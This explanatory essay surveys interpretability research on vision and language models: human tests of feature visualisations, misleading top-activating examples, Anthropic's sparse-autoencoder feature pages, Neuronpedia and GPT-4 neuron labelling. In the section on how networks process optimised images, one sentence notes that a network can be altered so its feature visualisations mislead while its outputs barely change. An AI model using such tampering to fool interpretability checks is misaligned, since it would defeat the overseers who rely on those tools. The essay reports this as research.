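Cammarata and his colleagues judged for themselves that their pictures explained the curve detectors. Researchers in Tübingen, Germany, began testing similar pictures on other people in 2020. They reasoned that someone who understands what a neuron responds to should be able to predict how strongly it will respond to a new photograph.

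### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people pairs of photographs and asked which one activated a channel of InceptionV1 more strongly. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Participants also saw reference images beside each pair, some that activated the channel very strongly and some that activated it very weakly. These were either optimised images or photographs from ImageNet. To make the task as easy as possible, the researchers took the two photographs in each pair from opposite ends of the channel's activation range.

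In the main experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 per cent with photographs. The optimised images clearly helped, since people did little better than chance without any reference images. But people were more confident with photographs, and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

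In a second experiment, with 23 people, the researchers varied the number of reference images. Accuracy was 65 per cent with a single optimised image and 73 per cent with a single photograph. This result matters for articles like *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, where one optimised image often stands for a neuron. People who knew about image networks did no better than those who didn't. Accuracy was slightly, but not significantly, higher for channels hand-picked as easy to interpret.

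The photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and her colleagues used photographs as test images because people usually want to know how a network handles real images. The comparison is therefore a fair test of usefulness, but it doesn't test the main argument for optimised images, which is that they isolate the cause of an activation.

### Covering part of a photograph

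A dog's eyes usually appear with the rest of its face, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to, whereas an optimised image might. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether optimised images help people predict how changing a photograph affects a unit's activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit in InceptionV1 and covered part of each with a plain square. They placed one square to keep the activation as high as possible and the other to make it as low as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

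The researchers recruited five groups of 50 people online and gave each group different references. The table compares the results with those of the earlier experiment.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Optimised images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Of the other two groups, one saw a mixture of both kinds and the other saw photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. They did about equally well. Without references, people scored 60 per cent, which is above chance, probably because they can guess that hiding the main object matters more than hiding a patch of sky.

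Optimised images gave people some idea of what caused the activation, but no more than ordinary photographs did. The squares were 90 pixels wide, which may be too large to separate an eye from the surrounding face, so the test could have missed an advantage in finer detail.

### Larger models and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger networks are easier to read, which they might be because they have room to give each feature its own neuron. More than 1,900 people did the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating references. They gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

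No network was easier to read than InceptionV1, the smallest and oldest of the nine. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time on average, and the newer designs did slightly worse. Photographs beat optimised images in every network where the researchers compared them. (They made no optimised images for vision transformers, because they doubted the available method.)

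They then made the task harder for two of the networks by replacing the most and least activating ImageNet photographs with ones from less extreme parts of each unit's activation range, beginning with the 99th percentile. The references stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with optimised images.

A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99 per cent of photographs do. In a collection of a million, it would rank about 10,000th, so a feature page with ten or twenty top examples would not show it. The researchers also could not identify in advance which units people would read reliably, since some that people read well in the easy task were hard to read in the harder one.

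Even the scores on the easy task may exaggerate what people understood. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the weakly activating references make it obvious that the neuron isn't a corn detector. A participant can reject a photograph of corn without knowing what the neuron does respond to. The paper describes a control experiment that replaces the strongly activating references with uninformative ones. If the task measured only understanding of the neuron, participants would then have to guess.

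### How a network processes an optimised image

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined the network instead of how people read the images. They chose units in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one category, so it is clear what the unit should detect. They argued that if the optimised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

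For each layer, they measured how similar two patterns of activation were, using a rank correlation, and rescaled the result:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{vis}}$ is the similarity between an optimised image and photographs of its category, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the similarity between photographs of one category, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ is the similarity between photographs of different categories. In an invented example, two cat photographs have a similarity of 0.5, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph 0.3, and a cat photograph and an image optimised for the cat category 0.32. The score is (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1, so the optimised image is hardly more similar to a cat photograph than an aeroplane photograph is.

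The real scores were close to zero in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and his colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in colour and texture, but some of the low scores came from layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects.

They conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". That is too general a conclusion from a test of one method on the category units of one network. For example, the optimised image for a curve detector, which is only a few layers from the pixels, agreed with the results from drawn curves. But the test is a good reason to distrust optimised images for units late in a network unless other evidence supports them. Someone with access to a network can also alter it to make its feature visualisations misleading while barely changing its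 behaviour on photographs.

### What the extremes can guarantee

Geirhos and his colleagues also asked what a perfect feature visualisation could guarantee. Suppose a reader knows exactly which image activates a neuron most, which activates it least, and both activations. For any other image, the reader can guess the midpoint and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The researchers proved that no better guarantee is possible for neural networks in general. For any method of guessing, there is a network with the same two extremes for which the error is at least

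$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

where $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest activations.

One neuron might respond to all fur and another only to a particular kind of dog, but both could have the same most and least activating images. A photograph of a cat might activate the first neuron at 9 out of 10 and the second at 1 out of 10. A reader who sees only the extreme images can't tell which neuron they are looking at, or even whether the cat's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

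Guarantees require strong assumptions, for example that the activation changes very slowly as the image changes. Feature visualisations can still be useful without a guarantee. The proof allows for the worst possible network, and Borowski's participants were right 82 per cent of the time on an ordinary one. The same reasoning applies to dataset examples taken only from the extremes. Geirhos and his colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other evidence.

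### One neuron with three meanings

In the tests with people, photographs did at least as well as optimised images, but which examples activate a neuron most depends on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a Google language model. For each neuron they examined, they looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

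The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer differed by dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about what songs meant. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these lists alone would have suggested a clear but incomplete label for the neuron.

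Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in lists of sentences to find out how common this was, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators in a pair found a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists for neurons, 82 per cent of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and 14 per cent of the lists of random sentences. A clear pattern was therefore no evidence that a neuron had a special role. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the collections.

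Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours with a topic in common. The four collections occupy largely separate regions, so the furthest sentences in another collection are likely to share a different topic. Some of the patterns may also have been imaginary, since one annotator found almost three times as many per list as another.

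Some neurons had a consistent meaning that the top sentences did not show. The researchers divided each collection into fifths by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each fifth. In any one collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs. This happened in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs. Chance alone would give 1.7 per cent in a single collection and far less in all four.

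The study mainly covered the last layer of one model, and used one activation for a whole sentence instead of one per token. Its advice to test an interpretation on several datasets applies more widely. A feature page should at least name the dataset its examples come from, so readers know which kinds of text could be missing.

### Ten inputs out of a million

The top ten can mislead even when the dataset is broad. Suppose a researcher runs a million passages through a language model, and one neuron responds to two kinds of text. (All the numbers are invented. Within each of these two kinds, activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.)

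| Kind of text | Passages | Average activation | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about songs | 500 | 8 | 4,000 |
| Legal documents | 60,000 | 4 | 240,000 |
| Everything else | 939,500 | 0 | 0 |

The tenth-highest activation will be about 10. Only about one legal document in a billion would reach that, because it is six standard deviations above their average activation. The top ten will therefore all be questions about songs, even though legal documents account for 98 per cent of the neuron's output. The first legal document will appear in roughly 220th place.

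A histogram of the activations wouldn't reveal the problem either. The number of active passages falls smoothly from its peak at 4, with no second peak at 8, because there are so many more legal documents. Zimmermann and colleagues found similarly smooth histograms in 2023 and argued from them that their harder photographs probably activated a unit for the same reasons as the most extreme ones. They may be right, but a smooth histogram can't rule out a second kind of input.

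Researchers often check a label by asking people whether it fits the top inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only how many strongly activating inputs match the label. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) instead measures the correlation between the label and the activation over all inputs. In the example, "questions about songs" would get ten out of ten on the top inputs, but its correlation is 0.17, compared with 0.95 for "legal documents".

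Real language models have more extreme cases. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled "monetary values and financial information" whose maximum activation, 156, occurs only on the marker that opens a text. The paper also lists features that are active on more than 90 per cent of all tokens. A list of top examples would not reveal how often these features are active, but a Neuronpedia page would, because it shows the share of active tokens.

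Examples from the whole range of activations, like those in the curve detector article, would expose most of these problems. The way a page displays each example matters too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that features in early layers often respond to a single small patch, which makes the whole photograph uninformative, so it shows the patches instead.

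### Better optimised images

The poor results for optimised images might be the fault of the 2017 method, which people had tuned mainly for InceptionV1. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a replacement called MACO. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). The older method adjusts both, and in modern networks it produces far more fine detail than real photographs contain. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average in ImageNet and searches only for the phases:

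$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

Here $r$ is the list of fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ is the list of phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves together. Fixing the magnitudes suits human vision because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

The researchers tested MACO on 174 people, using the covered-photograph task on units from the output layers of three networks. People did significantly better with MACO than with the older method, which was not significantly better than no pictures. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to interpret.

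*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts from photographs that strongly activate a neuron and looks for an image that produces similar activations in earlier layers, rather than the image that activates the neuron most. Suppose a channel that responds to dogs' noses has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 9 at four positions in a typical photograph. VITAL sorts each image's activations before comparing them, so an image that gives 9, 0, 0 and 1 matches perfectly, whereas an image full of noses, which might give 9, 9, 8 and 9, matches badly. For neurons inside the network, VITAL also gives little weight to channels that are active but irrelevant, such as those for the grass around an animal.

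In a test on nine inner neurons of the ResNet-50 network, 42 participants chose correctly 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the older method. A separate group of 58 people also rated VITAL's images highest. VITAL still fails on some images. Sorting discards the positions of the activations, and the researchers attribute errors such as the unrealistic structure of a Persian cat to the comparison method.

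Neither study included a group that saw only dataset examples, so neither shows that the new images work better than those examples. VITAL's images also depend more on the dataset than older ones do. If the top examples are misleading, an image designed to resemble them will probably mislead in the same way.

Optimised examples are also possible for text. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that receives a feature's direction and writes text meant to activate it. The best of eight attempts per feature activated 89 per cent of 512 features. For 31 per cent, it produced a higher activation than anything in a 10-million-token dataset, so even the top examples from a large dataset often fall well short of a feature's maximum.

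### Adding weights and circuits

Other researchers supplement the examples with evidence about how an activation arises. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, work with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates the calculation a layer performs instead of reconstructing the layer's activations. The direct contribution of an earlier feature $j$ to a later feature $i$ on token $t$ is

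$$a_j[t]\,(\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{e}_i)$$

where $a_j[t]$ is the earlier feature's activation, $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction it writes, and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the direction the later feature reads. The part in brackets is the same for every input, so researchers can calculate it without a dataset.

Their method, WeightLens, uses these fixed connections to find tokens that should activate a feature. It keeps only unusually strong connections, then runs the candidate tokens through the model and discards any that don't activate the feature. The method produced descriptions for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in a small Llama model from Meta. The remaining features mostly depend on context, and descriptions based on top examples are poor for them too.

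A companion method, CircuitLens, accounts for context by finding the earlier words that contributed to an activation through attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. For example, feature 619 in layer 12 of the Gemma model activates on a confusing variety of words. When CircuitLens hides everything except the contributing words, a reader can see that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned or marks with words like "the", "this" or "former".

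CircuitLens also examines how a feature affects the model's output. Feature 91 in layer 21 activates on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to make the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", which a page with only the activating words would not show.

WeightLens and CircuitLens also have weaknesses. A language model, rather than people, judged their descriptions. WeightLens did well on clarity, but descriptions based on top examples did better on purity, which measures whether the feature responds mainly to what the description mentions. CircuitLens still needs a dataset and a language model to write its descriptions.

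*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) adds two reconstructions to each top example image, one with the feature weakened and one with it strengthened. The difference between them is a more direct clue to what the feature represents than the original image alone.

### What a reader may infer

An optimised image shows one pattern that can strongly activate a neuron. It is a good source of hypotheses, especially in early layers, where a reader can test them with simple drawings. It doesn't show that photographs activate the neuron in the same way, and even a clean image doesn't rule out that other kinds of input also activate it.

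Top dataset examples show which images in one collection activate a neuron most. They are more useful than the older optimised images for predicting which other photographs will activate it very strongly. They don't show what the neuron usually responds to, or which part of an example causes the activation.

Agreement between a feature visualisation and the top examples is stronger evidence of what a neuron detects than either alone, provided the optimised image was not modelled on the same examples. A claim that a neuron detects only one thing also needs support from examples across the whole range of activations, results from a second dataset, and an experiment that changes the input or the network.

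## Anthropic's feature pages for language models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes feature pages for language models. Like the curve detector article, which used photographs, these pages include examples that activate a feature weakly as well as those that activate it most strongly. The examples are short passages of text rather than optimised images, and each token is shaded according to how strongly it activates the feature.

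### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic publishes its interpretability research on a website called the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all large language models. The site's first articles date from December 2021, five months after Distill stopped taking submissions. Anthropic describes the work as building heavily on Distill's Circuits thread, the series that included *Zoom In* and *Curve Detectors*. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, Distill's founding editors, co-wrote the site's main articles on sparse autoencoders.

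Unlike Distill, the site publishes one laboratory's work, and no outside reviewer can reject an article. It is also much less strict about what counts as a publication. The index lists full articles alongside exercises, videos, preliminary notes and 17 instalments of *Circuits Updates*, a series of collected small results published between May 2023 and November 2025.

### Getting data out of a model and into a figure

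Researchers study models in Python, but interactive figures run in a browser and need JavaScript. PySvelte, a library that Anthropic released in 2021, lets researchers create these figures from Python. Suppose a researcher wants to show how strongly each token in a sentence activates a neuron. A colleague who knows web programming writes the display once in Svelte, a framework for building web pages. The researcher can then call it as an ordinary Python function with the tokens and their activations, and the figure appears in the notebook. One more command publishes it as a web page.

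A figure can therefore start as a working tool and later appear in an article. This partly answers Matuschak's objection that explanatory figures seldom help researchers discover anything.

Anthropic's *PySvelte* library was less useful to people outside the company. Anthropic described it as "totally unsupported" in the notice at the top, and archived the code on 23 December 2021. The library included one display from Anthropic's own research, which shows the earlier tokens a model draws on as it processes each new one. To publish figures, users had to write their own code to send them to storage.

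Anthropic uses a tool called Garcon for the step before this, getting activations out of a large model. A researcher can load a small model on one machine and read any activation directly, but a large model runs across many chips, which makes this harder. Anthropic published a description of Garcon on the site, but outsiders can't use the tool on the company's models.

### The parts of a feature page

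For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues published pages for every feature in 90 dictionaries. They recommend starting with dictionary A/1, which has 4,096 features and comes from a small one-layer model. One of their main examples is feature A/1/3450, which they say responds to Arabic script. Readers can check this by looking up the feature by its number.

Claude writes the short label on each feature's page, based on 49 passages. Ten contain the feature's strongest activations, 24 come from weaker activation levels, and five are random. The other ten show the tokens that activate the feature most, but in different contexts. For a feature that responds to "the" in machine-learning text, for example, Claude also sees "the" in other kinds of text, which should make it less likely to label the feature "the word *the*".

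A histogram shows how often each activation strength occurs. The passages appear below it, grouped by activation level. Each shows the token whose activation is measured, with four tokens on either side. That is enough context to recognise Arabic, but a feature that depends on text a paragraph earlier may look arbitrary.

The page also lists the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely to come next. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect is almost linear, so the researchers could estimate it from the weights alone. A/1/3450 has an effect near zero on most tokens and a large positive effect on a small, separate group. This group contains Arabic characters and codes such as "\xd8", the first of the two bytes that represent many Arabic characters in UTF-8. A reader who doesn't know the encoding might mistake these codes for noise.

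Finally, the page shows what happens when the researchers remove the feature. They run a passage through the model up to the layer in question and replace the activations $\mathbf{a}$ with

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - f_i(\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $f_i(\mathbf{a})$ is the feature's strength and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction. Everything else in the layer stays the same, including whatever the dictionary fails to capture. They then run the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the originals. A blue underline means that removing the feature made a token less likely, so the feature had been helping to predict it. A red underline means the opposite.

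Removing A/1/3450 made the Arabic tokens in one passage harder to predict and the full stop easier. The article describes the underlines in this example as purple and orange, though its general explanation calls them blue and red. A reader can work out which colours correspond, but printing the numbers as well would be safer.

### Testing the Arabic feature

The researchers needed a measure of whether a piece of text is Arabic that didn't depend on the feature. For a string of text $s$, they used

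$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The right-hand side is easy to estimate because Arabic script has its own ranges of character codes. About 0.13 per cent of the training tokens are in Arabic script. If every character in a string is Arabic, $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ is 1, and the score is the natural logarithm of 1/0.0013, or about 6.6. If the string contains any other character, the researchers set the probability to one in ten billion, and the score is about −16.

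Bricken and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature are in Arabic script, more than 600 times the share in the training data. The figure rises to 98 per cent for activations above 5 and falls to 25 per cent when the feature is barely active. That is still nearly 200 times the share in the training data, but most of the weakest examples on the page will not be Arabic. The researchers argue that this matters little because strong activations have more effect on the model's predictions, which is a safe assumption in a one-layer model.

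The feature also misses some Arabic. It is often inactive on the prefix "al-" ("the"), where another feature, A/1/3134, is active instead. When the model splits an Arabic character into several tokens, A/1/3450 responds only to the last one, and A/1/3399 responds to the first. No single page covers everything the model does with Arabic, so a second browser shows every feature active on each token of 25 texts.

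Neuron pages alone would probably not have shown any of this. Only one neuron in the layer had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only in one of them. The neuron that best matched the feature's activations responded to a mix of non-English languages.

The researchers tested three more features in the same way. They also trained a second model from a different random start and looked for the most similar feature in it.

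| Feature | Correlation with the text measure | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script (A/1/3450) | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences (A/1/2937) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script (A/1/416) | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64, a way of writing data as plain characters (A/1/2357) | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The researchers blame the low figure for base64 mainly on their measure, which also counts other kinds of code. They checked a similar claim for DNA, which helps because this explanation could otherwise excuse any poor result. In a grid of random examples where the feature and the measure disagreed, the feature was right in all but two cases. The measure had rejected strings such as "TGG AGT" because of the space.

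All four features are cherry-picked, as the article acknowledges, because the test needs a kind of text that a simple rule can recognise. Most features, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no such rule.

### Blind ratings and automatic scores

To find out whether typical features are also easy to interpret, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated a random set of features and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored 412 groups of examples from 162 features and neurons, each group taken from one level of activation. The score, out of 14, combined his confidence in an interpretation, how well it fit the strong examples and the promoted tokens, and how specific it was. The median was 12 for groups from features and 0 for groups from neurons, because he usually couldn't form any hypothesis about a neuron.

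Bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the study had only one rater, who had also helped design the scoring. The blinding was probably imperfect too, because neurons are active on far more tokens than features and their examples look more mixed. The researchers also left out 460 of the 4,096 features because those features were never or almost never active. They invite readers to repeat the exercise by sorting the browser at random, which takes only a few minutes and is a good defence against cherry-picking.

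They also scored the features automatically. Claude read its own label for a feature and predicted the feature's activation on 540 tokens it had not seen. Features did better than neurons on this test. As a control, the researchers randomly shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed everything it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. The features from this dictionary had a higher median score than the real ones. Many of the control features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", which is easy to describe.

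A high score therefore shows that a label predicts when a feature is active, but the model may still have learned nothing interesting. The promoted tokens are better evidence because the autoencoder never sees them in training. When Claude used the labels to predict which tokens a feature promotes, its median accuracy was 74 per cent for real features, 53 per cent for neurons and 50 per cent (chance) for the shuffled model.

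### A browser for a much larger model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on its middle layer. Many of the features were "dead", meaning they were not active on any of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Features trained | Dead | Live features (approximate) | Features for San Francisco |
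|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The last column shows how one broad feature splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Larger dictionaries also cover rarer topics, though even the largest had features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, all of which the model could name.

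The article discusses only a few dozen of the more than 15 million live features. The researchers found many of them by giving the model a prompt about a topic and checking which features were active. They chose the four introductory examples because their interpretations were straightforward, and state that the examples are not representative. In a fairer test, they compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features were again easier to interpret.

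The printed examples for each feature come from the 20 passages that activate it most. For instance, those for feature 34M/31164353 all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Clicking on the number opens a larger random sample, which should also include weaker activations on other San Francisco landmarks. An interactive map lets readers browse features with similar directions. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are near the bridge feature, and features for tourist attractions in other countries are further away.

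The researchers couldn't use character codes to test a feature for a bridge, so they had another Claude model rate about 1,000 activations of each of the four features from 0 (text unrelated to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored highly and weak ones less so. The researchers found it harder to measure how often a feature fails to activate on relevant text. For the bridge, they checked only the first sentence of its Wikipedia article in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active one each time.

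### What readers cannot rerun

Anthropic keeps Claude 3 Sonnet closed for safety and commercial reasons. The article therefore doesn't give the model's size, and some of its plots have no units. It also uses a simplified tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), so the highlighted passages may not match the tokens the model processed.

The more serious problem is that readers can't try their own inputs. Templeton and colleagues relied on such tests to interpret feature 1M/1013764. The feature was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a piece of Python code, so it might have been a detector of typing errors. They then tried the same mistake in two other programming languages, where the feature was active, and in English prose, where it was not. It was also active on code that divides by zero. They concluded that it represents many kinds of errors in code.

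Anthropic's researchers also changed the feature's strength. When they raised it to three times its highest recorded value, the model invented an error message for code that worked. When they made it strongly negative, the model gave the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug. These experiments are much stronger evidence than a list of passages, but outsiders can only read the results. They would have to ask Anthropic to run other tests, such as a spelling mistake in a fourth language or a correct program that looks odd.

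Readers can still use the random samples to judge whether the label fits, but they have to trust that Anthropic drew the samples fairly. Anthropic also withheld the examples for one feature, related to drugs, violence and abuse, because they were unpleasant.

The 2023 article is easier for researchers outside Anthropic to check. Bricken and colleagues trained its small models on The Pile instead of Anthropic's own data so that others could reproduce the work.

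### Self-hosting and outside comments

Anthropic keeps the articles and feature pages on one site and controls both. This keeps the evidence together, whereas the evidence for the car detector in *Zoom In* is not all in one place. It also makes the design consistent, so a reader who has learned to read one dictionary's pages can read those for the other 89. But Anthropic could move or remove everything at once, and the recommended citation for *Towards Monosemanticity* gives a web address but no DOI.

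Feature pages also contain a lot of data. If each page showed 100 passages (an assumed figure) of nine tokens, with an activation and a removal effect for every token, a dictionary of 4,096 features would need about 7 million numbers, and one of 34 million features would need about 60 billion. This makes large collections expensive to host and difficult for anyone else to archive.

In place of formal peer review, Bricken et al. revised the article in response to comments from colleagues and outsiders. They also invited several external researchers to publish comments alongside it, an idea they took partly from Distill. The article includes a comment from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had repeated the work on a different one-layer model. He confirmed that many of the features were interpretable and released two trained autoencoders and a tutorial.

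Nanda also reported that more than half of his features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features detected the same direction, which he could not interpret, and on one input 95 per cent of them were active together. Anthropic had found a similar but much smaller group in A/1, and suspected that the training method had produced it.

A replication like this is more valuable than most referees' reports, and readers can see it without leaving the article. However, Anthropic chose the commenters from people it had already discussed the results with, and they could not delay publication. Nanda's replication tests the method rather than the individual feature pages, since his model has no feature A/1/3450.

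### Results from the lab meeting

Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates* asks readers to treat its results as they would "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, rather than as a mature paper. Anthropic repeated the request in July. In another update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team cautions that it keeps finding interpretable features but lacks clear evidence that they are the "true features" or that it has found them all.

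The warning is justified. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that fewer than 1 per cent of its features were dead after training, and that dictionaries with several million features had caused no problems. In May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* used the same definition and reported 35 per cent dead features in the 4M dictionary and 65 per cent in the 34M one. The April figure may have been correct for the smaller models the team was studying then, but it would have been far too low for a commercial model.

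The two kinds of publication are not always separate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* only summarises how the researchers trained their autoencoders and refers readers to the April update for the details. Anyone who wants to reproduce the method therefore has to rely on a text that Anthropic asks readers not to treat as a mature paper.

### A static copy in 2026

In May 2026, *Scaling Monosemanticity* also appeared as a PDF on the preprint server arXiv, with a link to the web version. The PDF includes the feature numbers, the printed passages and the experimental results, so the argument would survive if Anthropic's site closed. Its text still refers readers to the interactive map and to clickable feature numbers for more examples, but both are on the website. Without the site, readers would lose the random samples they need to check the passages that the authors selected.

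## Neuronpedia: one shared site behind many papers

Neuronpedia publishes feature pages for almost anyone's dictionaries, including those from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and independent researchers, while Anthropic publishes pages for its own. In late 2026, Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data, and visitors could search over 50 million features. Like Microscope, it gives each component its own web address, but it also runs many of the models, so visitors can test a feature on their own text.

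Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site in 2023, and its first users were players of a game.

### A game of naming neurons

In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) writes that the site began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data from OpenAI and from Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's collection of top examples. Lin soon turned it into a game in which players saw the passages that most activated a neuron, then voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one. Later versions had pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Lin hoped to use the explanations to train models that could explain neurons accurately.

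Nobody had an answer key for the neurons, so Lin awarded points using a scoring method that OpenAI had published in May 2023. Each score cost him about 24 cents, and he initially limited players to three new explanations a day.

### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small. First, GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation. Then a simulator, also GPT-4, reads only the explanation and some passages, and predicts the activation on each token. Finally, a program compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is essentially their correlation:

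$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the simulated one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "red" and weakly to "crimson". The table scores three explanations on a six-word passage. (All the numbers are invented.)

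| | the | red | door | and | crimson | curtain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | |
| "the word *red*" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| "shades of red" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.89 |
| "parts of a room" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −0.44 |

The method easily rejects the third explanation. But it scores "the word *red*" slightly higher than "shades of red", although only "shades of red" covers both words that activate the neuron. If the passage had not included "crimson", both would have scored 1. Lin noticed a similar flaw in the game. When a neuron's top passages contained "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", "the word *cat*" often scored higher than "*cat* with a colour before it".

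### The published scores

GPT-4's explanations were mostly poor. In the blog post accompanying the paper, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose slowly with better explainer models and fell sharply for neurons from larger models.

Bills and colleagues also searched for directions, or mixtures of neurons, that would be easier to explain. Bau Lab's summary, *Automated Interpretability*, gives average scores of 0.718 for these directions in layer 10 and 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the researchers had optimised them for high scores, but it was an early sign that single neurons might be the wrong thing to explain.

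Players of the game submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and Lin reports that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. This is weak evidence that players were better than GPT-4, since two equally good explainers would each win about half the time. Players could also see existing explanations before writing their own, and could skip difficult neurons. Still, in OpenAI's own tests, people wrote better explanations than GPT-4.

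### What a label can hide

OpenAI's method is based only on which inputs activate a neuron. A neuron that activates on full stops might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The label "full stops" would get the same high score in both cases.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 labels in two stricter ways. The first test checked whether a neuron activates on all the strings that refer to the concept in its label, and on no others. The second checked whether changing the neuron's activation changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits the label, as it should if the neuron carries the concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy".

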